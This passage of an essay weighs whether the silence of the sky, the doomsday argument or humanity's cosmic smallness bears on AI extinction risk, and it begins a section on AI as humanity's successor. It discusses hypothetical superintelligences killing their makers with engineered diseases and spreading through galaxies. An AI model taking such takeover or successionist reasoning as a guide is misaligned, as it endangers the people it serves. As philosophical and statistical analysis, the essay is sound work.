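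The author measures a civilisation's growth by its energy use, on a scale named after the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev. A Type I civilisation uses roughly the energy available on its planet, a Type II the whole output of its star, and a Type III the output of its galaxy. By the author's count, humanity has already multiplied its energy use by about ten million. It would have to use a thousand times today's level to reach Type I, and about ten trillion times today's level to reach Type II. The author expects something to stop growth before energy use multiplies by another ten million, well short of Type II.

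Growing ten-trillion-fold takes 43 doublings. At 2% growth a year that is about 1,500 years, and an economy of machines that doubled every year would need 43. Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so the author has a good answer to the suggestion that AI has killed its makers on many planets but hasn't yet had time to become visible.

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues about alien civilisations, "Where are they?" The Milky Way has about 300 billion stars, so one might expect many civilisations even if only a tiny fraction of stars have one, yet we have seen no sign of any. This tension is called the Fermi paradox. Distance alone doesn't resolve it, because most estimates of how long it would take to settle the whole galaxy are around ten million years, according to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018).

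In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) gave that name to whatever step makes it rare for dead matter to give rise to a civilisation visible across space. He asked how far along this filter we are. If the hard step was the origin of life, we have already passed it, but if it is still ahead of us, we will probably fail at it, as nearly everyone else did.

Even a small part of the filter would be dangerous if it lay ahead. Astronomers can see over 10²⁰ stars, and none has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so a star's chance of doing so must be below about one in 10²⁰. Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, supposed that a tenth of the filter, or two of those twenty powers of ten, is still to come. Our chance of getting through would then be below 1%.

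### What silence can tell us about AI

We can test the argument with Bayes' rule, under which evidence supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis made the evidence more likely than its rivals did. Here the evidence is that we see no alien civilisations, and the main competing hypotheses are that superintelligent AI usually kills its makers and that it usually serves them.

Suppose that n civilisations have built superintelligence near enough to us, and long enough ago, for us to see the results. Let h be the chance that such an AI kills its makers. Let a be the chance that a killer AI then expands visibly, and b the chance that an obedient AI does so on its makers' behalf. If the civilisations are independent of one another, then

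P(silence) = (1 − h × a − (1 − h) × b)ⁿ

If a and b are equal, h drops out and the formula becomes (1 − a)ⁿ. The absence of visible aliens is then evidence that few civilisations reached this stage, or that few of them expanded, but it is no evidence about whether AI kills its makers. A commenter on the essay made the same point by asking whether an AI that destroyed its civilisation would be any more likely to expand than a civilisation that survived.

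The absence of visible aliens would perhaps count against the danger if we knew that other civilisations had built superintelligence. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI that kills its makers has a 90% chance of expanding visibly, and an obedient one only 50%, since its makers might prefer to stay at home. If ten civilisations have built superintelligence, the chance of seeing none of them is about one in a thousand if AI always obeys, and one in ten billion if it always kills, so silence would strongly favour obedient AI. But silence is certain if nobody is out there, which makes that a far better explanation than either kind of AI.

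Suppose you think it equally likely that there are ten such civilisations or none, and that AI always kills its makers or always obeys them. After you search the sky and see no sign of anyone, your confidence that there are no such civilisations should rise from 50% to 99.95%, and your confidence that AI always kills its makers should fall from 50% to 49.98%.

The argument therefore works only if we are almost certain beforehand that other civilisations exist. The essay's author bases this certainty on the Copernican principle, but the principle is a working assumption, and the absence of visible civilisations is evidence against applying it here. Earth is also not a randomly chosen planet. Anyone who asks how common intelligent life is must live somewhere that has it, even if there is only one such place. Because of this observer selection effect, our own existence does not show that life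 like ours is common.

If the author is right that something halts growth everywhere, perhaps because interstellar travel is too hard or nobody can build collectors around a star, that limit would constrain friendly and hostile AI equally. It would also do little to protect us, because an AI doesn't need the output of a star to kill everyone. An engineered disease takes far less energy than people already use, and an AI could run all of Earth's industry without being visible from another star.

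The author replies that an AI would be unlikely to stop growing in the narrow range where it could kill us but not yet be visible across space. That would be true if AIs stopped at random points, but a physical limit within that range would stop every AI there. The author also allows that self-annihilation may be what stops growth, and concludes that there are good reasons to worry about the Great Filter. On that reading, the absence of visible aliens is not reassuring, and only makes the author more afraid of some other disaster than of AI.

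### Could AI be the Great Filter?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the silence, that AI must be what destroys civilisations, but this argument has the same flaw. Hostile AI could explain the absence of aliens, but not the absence of their machines. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, an online essay whose title abbreviates "unfriendly AI", points out that an AI that killed its makers and spread through space would itself be the kind of expanding presence that nobody has seen.

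Two common beliefs, that the Great Filter lies ahead and that expanding AI is the main threat, therefore make each other less likely. If the filter lies ahead, many civilisations would have reached our stage, and some of their AIs should be visible. Anyone confident that expanding AI is the main threat should therefore think that the filter is mostly behind us. This is no objection to MIRI's position. A commenter on the essay replied that nobody at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had ever thought that hostile AI explained the silence.

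*The Great Filter is early or AI is hard* reaches the related conclusion that the filter must be behind us unless AI is hard to build. If AI could easily colonise the universe, the filter must strike before a civilisation builds it. The progress of 2026 makes it less plausible that building AI is hard enough to explain why we see no alien civilisations. Commenters suggested that species might instead tend to destroy themselves just before they build superintelligence. One thought this unlikely because civilisations would discover technologies in different orders, so a danger that came just before AI on one planet might come long after it on another.

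The astronomer Michael Garrett makes the fullest case for AI as the filter. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that AI develops much faster than space travel, so a civilisation meets superintelligence while it is still confined to one planet and a single disaster can end it. He estimates that civilisations able to send radio signals typically last only 100 to 200 years. To find how many exist at once, he uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which they arise by how long they last. With optimistic assumptions about life, one arises in the Milky Way every century:

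N ≈ 0.01 per year × L

Here L is the average lifetime in years and N is the number of civilisations at any one time. If L is 100 to 200 years, N is 1 or 2, so it would be no surprise that radio searches have found nobody.

That is a reasonable explanation of why we hear no radio signals, but it doesn't explain why nothing has spread through the galaxy. One civilisation a century comes to ten million in the past billion years. If only one in a million of them left behind an AI that kept expanding, there would have been ten such AIs, and any of them would probably have had time to reach us. As Sandberg and colleagues say of all such proposals, it isn't enough for 99% of civilisations to destroy themselves, because the mechanism has to be almost perfectly reliable.

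Garrett himself says that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to exploring space. His proposal works only if the machines are nearly always destroyed too, or nearly always stay near their home planet. In one of his two main examples, automated weapons start a nuclear war that destroys both people and computers before superintelligence arrives. In the other, a superintelligence releases a lethal virus, but he doesn't explain what would then happen to the superintelligence.

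In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) suggests why machines might go extinct like their makers. He argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to its owners' existence, and that even a well-behaved AGI would inherit this weakness. Horseshoe crabs, which lack general intelligence, have lasted over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. But humans are his only example of a generally intelligent species, and we aren't extinct, so his evidence falls far short of showing that intelligence destroys itself almost every time.

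Machines might also not try to expand. Commenters suggested that an AI might stay put if its makers had confined it to one source of energy, or if it had learned to produce its own reward signal and pursued nothing else. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) rejects the idea that all AI would stay at home, because what is rational depends on a system's goals, and many goals would justify at least sending out probes or archives. Such probes could be small and quiet enough for us to miss. If so, AI takeovers could be common across the galaxy without our knowing, and the absence of visible aliens would not be evidence against them.

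### Perhaps nobody is there

Sandberg and colleagues, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, think the Fermi paradox comes from a mistake about probability. People usually multiply single best guesses for each term in the Drake equation, which treats every guess as certain even though some are highly uncertain.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simple example. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The middle value of each is 0.1, so multiplying the middle values gives one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars we should then expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of there being none is less than one in 10⁴³. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny. Using only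 the middle values leaves out this possibility.

The real uncertainty is far larger, mostly because nobody knows how easily life begins. The three researchers used a range for this with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. On average, their model gives 27 million detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, but the median is only 0.32. A small number of possibilities with enormous populations pull the average up. They found a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before taking any account of the silence. They then updated those figures on several kinds of evidence:

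| Evidence | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has spread to our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

One can object that "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" relies on its researchers' own range for the origin of life. So the paper also includes a method that randomly combines only other people's published guesses. This gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. On those figures, it would still be no great surprise if the galaxy held no one else.

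Their most useful result for the argument about AI is that the silence reduces the median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but reduces the median estimate of how long civilisations last by a factor of 2 at most. Nearly all of the change falls on how often life begins because that is the factor we know least about. They conclude that the silence is "only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct". This counts against both Garrett's use of the silence as a warning and the forum essay's use of it as comfort. The conclusion would change if scientists learned enough about the origin of life to cut the uncertainty over the earlier steps to less than seven powers of ten.

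### Aliens we would not see coming

Alternatively, expanding civilisations may exist but be very far away. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) divides aliens into two kinds. Loud aliens, also called "grabby", expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they control. Quiet aliens fail to do at least one of these things.

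A different puzzle is why we are here so early. Suppose life must get through several hard steps, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of getting through n of them in time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear long after ours. The proposed explanation is that loud aliens will eventually fill the universe, and a civilisation like ours can arise only in a region they haven't yet taken.

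Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. We don't see them because they travel almost as fast as their own light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that started a billion light years away and spread at half the speed of light would be visible to us for a billion years before it arrived. At 99% of the speed of light, it would be visible for only about ten million. Most civilisations that have not yet met one this fast will therefore see no sign of it.

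The forum essay rejects this explanation because our small group of galaxies contains over a trillion stars, and loud aliens from any of them would have reached us by now. But in the model, each loud civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so we shouldn't expect even one to have started in our group.

The model is speculative. It treats the present as a typical time for a loud civilisation to arise, and the number of hard steps could plausibly be anything from 3 to 12. If it is roughly right, we can't tell from an empty sky whether the expanders are living creatures, machines they control or machines that killed them.

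The model also implies that if even one other quiet civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, the chance that a quiet civilisation becomes loud must be below about one in 10,000. Evidence of a quiet civilisation nearby, even a dead one, would therefore be bad news for anyone who hopes that humanity will spread through space.

### The search for Dyson spheres

So far we have assumed that the sky shows no signs of alien civilisations, but astronomers have looked closely at only a small part of it. A commenter on the forum essay noted that the best star catalogue, from the European Gaia telescope, covers about 1% of the stars in the Milky Way.

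A Dyson sphere that catches half of a star's light should make the star look half as bright and give off the captured energy as heat, which shows up as extra infrared light. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) looked for this combination in *Project Hephaistos*. They began with about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years and kept the 320,000 or so with usable infrared measurements. They compared these with 220,745 simulated stars that had partial Dyson spheres, and removed objects such as young stars wrapped in dust. Seven candidates remained, all small, dim red stars.

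The James Webb Space Telescope observed two of the seven stars in 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, report that the extra infrared came from distant galaxies almost directly behind the stars. The older telescope's images were too blurred to separate the galaxies from the stars. Other astronomers found signs of the same kind of error in most of the seven.

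A search that found no Dyson spheres among 320,000 stars covered roughly one in a million of the stars in our galaxy. An earlier, cruder study of more than 100 million stars could, at best, set an upper limit of about one star in 100,000 with a partial Dyson sphere. If that limit held across the Milky Way, there could still be three million partial Dyson spheres in it.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks astronomers have ruled out Dyson spheres, but a weaker one to the forum essay, which is about AI that never stops growing. Such an AI would spread beyond one star and could fill a galaxy in about ten million years, and astronomers can check whole galaxies much more easily than single stars. The survey of 100,000 galaxies that Sandberg and colleagues used found none in which a civilisation was taking more than 85% of the starlight. Galaxy-wide takeovers therefore seem to be rare, though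 modest ones could be common. A lack of civilisations, or limits on expansion, would explain this better than AI being safe.

### The doomsday argument

The assumption that we are typical can also lead to a much gloomier conclusion. The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie applied it to our place in human history. Their argument relies only on counting people and, unlike failed prophecies of the end of the world, sets no date.

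*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) illustrates the argument with round numbers. About 60 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the total number who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Being about the 60 billionth person is unremarkable if the total is 200 billion, but surprising if it is 200 trillion, because you would then be among the first 0.03% of all humans. Similarly, if you draw ticket number 60 from a box that holds either 200 tickets or 200,000, you should suspect that it holds 200.

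Any particular place in the order of births is a thousand times more likely if the total is a thousand times smaller. Suppose you started out thinking that the small total had only a 1% chance. Bayes' rule then gives

P(small total) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.91

So 1% becomes 91%. Even if you had started at one in a thousand, you would end at about 50%.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a version of the doomsday argument based on how long humanity has existed. If we are living at a random moment in our species' history, there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of it. The future should then last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. Taking our species to be 200,000 years old, Gott concluded that humanity probably has between 5,100 and 7.8 million years left.

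Neither version implies that humanity will end soon by everyday standards. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, it would take over a thousand years to reach a total of 200 billion. The argument also doesn't identify a cause. It raises the odds of anything that would keep the total small, including a plague, a war, hostile AI or people having fewer children.

Hardly anyone finds this argument convincing at first, but it is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with it. *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* objects that nobody can draw a random sample from all the humans who will ever live until the last one has died. But the calculation requires only a judgement of how surprising your place in history would be under each hypothesis, not a real sample.

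Olum has a better objection, that the argument ignores how likely you were to exist. If 200 trillion people ever live, you have a thousand times as many chances to be one of them as you would if only 200 billion did. Multiplying the odds of the larger total by a thousand exactly cancels the doomsday shift, so the probability of the smaller total falls from 91% back to 1%. Philosophers call the principle behind this correction the self-indication assumption.

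He compares two experiments that differ in how the occupants are chosen. In both, a researcher tosses a coin and fills ten numbered rooms if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten. In the first experiment, the researcher picks the occupants at random from a huge pool. You were much more likely to be picked after tails, but much less likely to then get one of the first ten rooms. These effects cancel, so the chance of heads is still 50%. In the second, the researcher had promised you a place whatever happened, and the chance of heads is 99%. In the doomsday argument, you have a guaranteed place in history, like the person in the second experiment, but it is hard to see who could have guaranteed it.

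The argument also has consequences that are difficult to believe. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding in a way that would damage Earth without killing everyone. People firmly plan to colonise space if the star explodes, and only then, which would greatly increase the number of future humans. The doomsday argument implies that this plan makes the explosion unlikely, because an explosion would put us among the very first humans. The same reasoning applies even if the star has already exploded and the light hasn't reached us yet. Olum takes this as a sign that the reasoning is wrong, which seems right.

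Finally, the doomsday argument depends on who counts as "us". If one result of the coin toss would have filled the other 990 rooms with chimpanzees, the doomsday reasoner must decide whether he could have been a chimpanzee. The same problem arises with machines. If conscious AIs count, a future in which AI killed us and filled the galaxy with minds like its own would contain an enormous number of "us", so the argument would count against that future. If only humans count, the argument makes the same future more likely.

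However, people who use self-indication to escape Carter and Leslie's doomsday argument seem to run into another one. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* describes how Katja Grace combined self-indication with the Great Filter. If the filter comes late, many civilisations reach our stage before failing, whereas few get this far if it comes early. Self-indication favours whichever hypothesis puts more people in our position, so it favours a filter that is still ahead of us.

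*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* suggests that we may escape this argument too, because we could be living in a computer simulation. A civilisation that survived its filter could run vast numbers of simulated people like us, and self-indication would favour that possibility even more strongly. Most people will find this reply no easier to believe than the argument it answers. Even if Grace's argument is sound, though, it gives us more reason to fear dangers that leave nothing visible behind, such as a war or an engineered disease, than an AI that would go on to fill the galaxy.

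## Would human extinction matter in a universe this large?

The observable universe contains around 300 sextillion stars. If we shrank its 13.8-billion-year history to one calendar year, our species would appear about eleven minutes before midnight on 31 December. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013), the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane collects reactions to facts like these, including Stephen Hawking's remark that we are "just a chemical scum on a moderate-sized planet". The value version of the insignificance objection is that, because we are so insignificant, the end of humanity would not matter much. Someone who accepts this can still agree that AI will probably kill everyone.

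### From small to insignificant

The reasoning seems to go like this:

1. Humanity takes up a tiny part of the universe and has existed for a tiny part of its history.
2. Anything so small and brief is insignificant.
3. It does not matter much if something insignificant comes to an end.
4. So it would not matter much if AI ended humanity.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in "The Absurd" (1971) that our being small and short-lived compared with the universe is not a good reason to think our lives don't matter. Even if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, he wrote, that makes a difference only if things have to matter then in order to matter at all. Whether someone's agony matters today doesn't depend on whether it will matter in a million years. Nagel thought the same about size and length of life: a pointless life of seventy years would be just as pointless if it lasted for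 ever, and we wouldn't acquire a purpose by growing until we filled the universe.

We can apply Nagel's test to extinction. If astronomers discovered that nothing existed beyond the solar system, humanity would be a much larger share of everything there is, but nobody would think that killing eight billion people had become worse.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, told a discussion society in 1925 that the size of the universe did not humble him at all. Stars are big, he admitted, but "they cannot think or love". He added that he took no credit for weighing nearly seventeen stone (about 108 kg). Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Frank Plumpton Ramsey* reproduces part of the talk.

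In *My Philosophical Development*, Bertrand Russell quoted Ramsey's remark as "expressing what I do not feel". Astronomy dominated Russell's imagination, and he was convinced that life and experience have little causal importance in the cosmos. Yet he didn't think size made anything valuable either. As Kahane notes, Russell once pointed out that Isaac Newton was much smaller than a hippopotamus.

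Russell's feeling may have been about power. Hughes (2017), in *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, argues that people who feel insignificant under the stars are noticing how little they can affect. Something can have great causal significance but no value, as when a mass of warm air turns a storm into a hurricane over uninhabited land. Hughes suspects that if we could steer distant galaxies, we would feel pleased with ourselves, however large the universe was.

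That is a plausible account of the feeling, but it doesn't support the value version. Hughes himself says that power is valuable only for what we can do with it, and that most of what we care about is on Earth. A machine that rearranged galaxies would have enormous causal significance even if it felt nothing and nobody was left to benefit.

### If we are alone, and if we are not

Some philosophers, such as Bernard Williams, dismiss the idea of cosmic significance. Kahane thinks it makes sense, as long as we distinguish significance from value. Pain is bad because of how it feels, so it is equally bad in a small universe and a large one. But something's significance, or how much attention it deserves, also depends on what else of value is in view. Someone who has just seen a terrible accident shouldn't fuss about a stain on their suit, even though the stain is no smaller than on any other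 day.

Other things can therefore make us less significant only if they have value themselves. Your agony is a small part of what deserves attention if many others are suffering around you, but if you are the only sufferer, the size of the room makes no difference. As far as anyone knows, nearly all of the universe is empty of anything that has value.

For Kahane, our significance depends on whether anybody else is out there. If there are many other civilisations, some with far greater achievements than ours, our extinction would make little difference to the whole. If there are none, humans and other animals on Earth may be the only things of value anywhere, and we would then have "immense cosmic significance". He thinks we can't yet tell which is true, though Sandberg and colleagues' estimates suggest we are probably alone in the observable universe.

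On Kahane's account, then, the value version shares a weakness with the evidence version, because both fail if nobody else is out there.

Kahane assumes that lifeless things have little or no value of their own. Someone could object that canyons are valuable for their beauty, and that other planets must have trillions of them. He replies that it would be absurd to look up at the night sky and feel insignificant because there are so many canyons. He also assumes that humans have some special value compared with other animals, which most people accept but some environmentalists deny.

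Even if the galaxy is full of other civilisations, that is no reason to worry less about AI. A fire that kills everyone in a school is no less a disaster because millions of other schools exist. People deciding whether to build a superintelligence are comparing possible futures for Earth, and distant civilisations would be the same in all of them.

Lo Sapio (2024), in *The Ethics of Astrobiology and the Cosmic Bet Argument*, argues that because we don't know whether we matter to the cosmos, we should bet that we do and try to survive. He reasons that extinction would be bad for us either way, and if we do matter, it might be bad for the cosmos too. But the bet leaves out the possibility that survival would be terrible, for instance if our descendants spread cruelty to other planets. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously will want a reason to think a human future would be good.

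### Three views of extinction by AI

When philosophers disagree about whether extinction would be bad, they are seldom arguing about the size of the universe. The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and sorts the main positions into three groups:

- On the **equivalence view**, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and deaths involved in going extinct.
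- On the **further-loss view**, it is also bad because of what the world loses once no humans exist.
- On the **pro-extinctionist view**, it would be better if there were no humans, though getting to that state might be terrible.

To see how these differ, imagine two ways a superintelligence might end humanity. In one, it kills everyone with drones and engineered diseases. In the other, it persuades everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, and the last people die peacefully about 120 years later.

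| View | AI kills everyone | AI persuades everyone to stop having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Terrible, and worse still because of the lost future | Very bad, because of the lost future |
| Pro-extinctionist | Terrible while it happens, but the world is better afterwards | Good |

On the equivalence view, nothing special happens when the last person dies. A disaster that killed everyone would be worse than one that left a million survivors, but only because a million more people would die. It could still involve a kind of suffering that other disasters don't, because people could no longer comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world. Torres, who mostly holds this view, thinks we have very strong reasons to prevent such a catastrophe.

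People who hold a further-loss view disagree about what the loss would be. Some count the happiness of people who would never be born. Others think of science and art, or of projects that earlier generations began and nobody would finish. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" for everyone to refuse to have children.

The philosopher David Benatar, the best-known pro-extinctionist, argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. If so, people who are never born lose nothing. Other pro-extinctionists cite poverty, violence, or the harm humans do to other species. Nearly all of them oppose killing people to bring about extinction, but the Gaia Liberation Front has called for somebody to exterminate humanity with designer diseases.

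None of these positions depends on how large the universe is. Benatar's argument, if sound, would be just as sound in a much smaller universe. Nearly everyone in all three groups agrees that it would be terrible for an AI to kill eight billion people. Even philosophers who would like humanity to die out therefore offer little support for the value version.

### The case from a very large future

The further-loss view can make extinction look far worse than any other disaster. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. At today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and the second only about 80 million more. On the equivalence view, the first war has most of the badness of the second. Parfit thought the second was many times worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants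 might flourish for an extremely long time.

The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that 500 trillion people would live in the future if humanity lasted another ten million years with a steady population and 100-year lifespans. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, also counted people who might live as software on computers powered by the stars, and estimated at least 10⁵⁸ future lives. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord hoped for a vast future but put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Lo Sapio quotes Ord's argument that if we are the only moral agents in the universe, we alone are responsible for its history.

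With numbers this large, tiny changes in risk seem to outweigh almost everything else. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 of the people now alive, on average. If we count Sagan's future people, it would save 500 million lives. With Bostrom's figure, even a cut of one in 10⁴⁰ would be worth 10¹⁸ lives, over a hundred million times the present population.

Some critics think this is the argument that overrates humanity. The philosopher Peter Singer warned in *The Hinge of History*, published by Project Syndicate in 2021, that viewing today's problems this way can "shrink those problems to almost nothing" and justify almost anything that makes us more likely to survive long enough to spread beyond Earth. Singer had earlier been on the other side, writing with two co-authors in 2013 that the worst thing about extinction would be that there would be no future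 generations.

Singer's warning gives us a reason to distrust calculations in which a chance of one in 10⁴⁰ outweighs the interests of everyone alive, especially since nobody can estimate such a chance. It doesn't show that future people count for nothing.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe what a government might do if it took these calculations literally. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, build sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to cover the cost. Voters would soon vote that government out. Ord thinks concern about extinction doesn't have to lead to such policies. He thinks many moral views can hold that it would be especially bad for our generation to end humanity, and can appeal to the past as well as the future for reasons.

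### What a dangerous future is worth

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad, who also criticised the theorems about power-seeking, accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully. He objects instead that if extinction is as likely as pessimists think, we shouldn't expect a very long future, so there is less to save.

His simplest model assumes that each century we survive has the same value, v, and that each century brings the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

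V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

If the risk of extinction is 20% every century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks unchanged. Our chance of surviving the century goes up by fr. If we do survive, we get this century's value plus the value of the future after it:

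v + v(1 − r) / r = v / r

The benefit of the cut is the extra chance of survival multiplied by what we gain if we survive:

fr × v / r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2% risk. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to prevent extinction, but we would probably die out soon afterwards anyway.

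Pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk even more if we measure the cut in percentage points. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2% a century, but only 0.005 of a century if it is 20%. Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one strengthens the case somewhat. If their value grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 4.5 centuries like ours, while the same proportional cut in a 0.2% risk is worth about 50,000.

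These results are modest only compared with figures like Bostrom's. At today's population, a century contains roughly ten billion lifetimes, so even 0.005 of a century is about 50 million lifetimes. Thorstad's model is a reason to doubt that preventing extinction has astronomical value, but it doesn't support the idea that extinction wouldn't matter.

The model also depends heavily on the assumption that risk stays constant. Sagan suggested that civilisations go through a "time of perils", when they have dangerous technology but haven't yet learned to control it. If we get through ours and the risk then falls, surviving this century is worth much more. Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period:

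| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

He compares this to having a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger ends after the weekend, you should do a lot to stay alive until Monday. If it lasts all year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do, so you might as well enjoy the time you have.

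Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall quickly enough. New technology made the present dangerous, and there will be more of it. Some people hope that we will become wiser, but they don't explain how this would make us thousands of times safer. Others hope to settle space, which would protect us from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 this century. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence could take over Earth but be unable to deal with "a few stubborn Martian colonists".

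However, many people who worry about AI expect AI itself to end the dangerous period, a possibility Thorstad leaves aside. A first superintelligence with the right goals might protect us from every later danger, while one with the wrong goals might leave no later human centuries to protect. With one dangerous century and a risk of 0.1% in each century afterwards, the same 10% cut is worth 20v, 200 times as much as under constant risk. But if many AI systems go on competing, and any new one could turn out badly, constant risk may be closer to the truth. We therefore can't use his result to settle how much is at stake with AI unless we know which of these to expect.

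Uncertainty about future risk also makes a big difference. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think it either very likely or very unlikely that humans will survive for a billion years. Someone might be 99% sure that the risk will always be 20% a century, but give a 1% chance to its falling to 0.01% after this century. For them, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 2.1v, 21 times its value under constant risk. This is a good reply to anyone who relies only on Thorstad's simplest model. But nearly all of that value comes from a possibility that the person thinks is 99% likely to be false, and Singer's worry applies again if the probabilities get much smaller.

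### Counting only people alive today

We can avoid all these difficulties by leaving future people out, as Gowers did when he calculated that a 0.1% cut in the probability of extinction would save over eight million lives. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, since cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth of itself would save only about 800,000. Either way, his calculation assumes only that it is bad when people die, not that humanity is special or has a long future.

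Shulman and Thornley make a more detailed case with the kind of cost-benefit analysis that the US government already uses for road safety. They consider a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and assume that the programme would make one less likely by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Their calculation then has four steps:

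1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit might not come until the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

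About 80% of this, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. The programme is therefore worth its cost even if we ignore future generations and everyone outside the United States.

The weakest part is the estimate that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 points, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. The programme would no longer be worth $400 billion if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points. Most of the money would go on preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley put the cost of the AI part at up to $10 billion, which on their other assumptions would be worth spending if it cut the risk by at least one in 65,000.

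Even optimists can think this is achievable. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.05% a decade, so $10 billion would be well spent if it removed about a thirtieth of the risk. It might not, because nobody knows how well safety research works. But people can doubt that the research would work without thinking that humanity is unimportant.

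Thorstad accepts that some efforts to prevent extinction may be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today. Shulman and Thornley go further, arguing that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that put future generations first.

The two approaches differ most over measures that do little for people alive today, such as refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and help civilisation recover. Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend only as much on refuges as present citizens are willing to pay. Someone with a further-loss view might want to spend much more, while someone with an equivalence view might prefer to spend the money on hospitals.

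## Would it be a loss if AI took humanity's place?

In the successor version of the insignificance objection, successionists argue that AI would be a better heir to the future than we are, so our disappearance need not be a loss. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody on Earth to do science or make music, whereas a superintelligence that did so would still be here and might do both better than we ever could.

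### Mind children and worthy successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec set out an influential early version of this idea in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He thought of intelligent robots as our offspring, who would outgrow us as natural children do, while we faded away like elderly parents.

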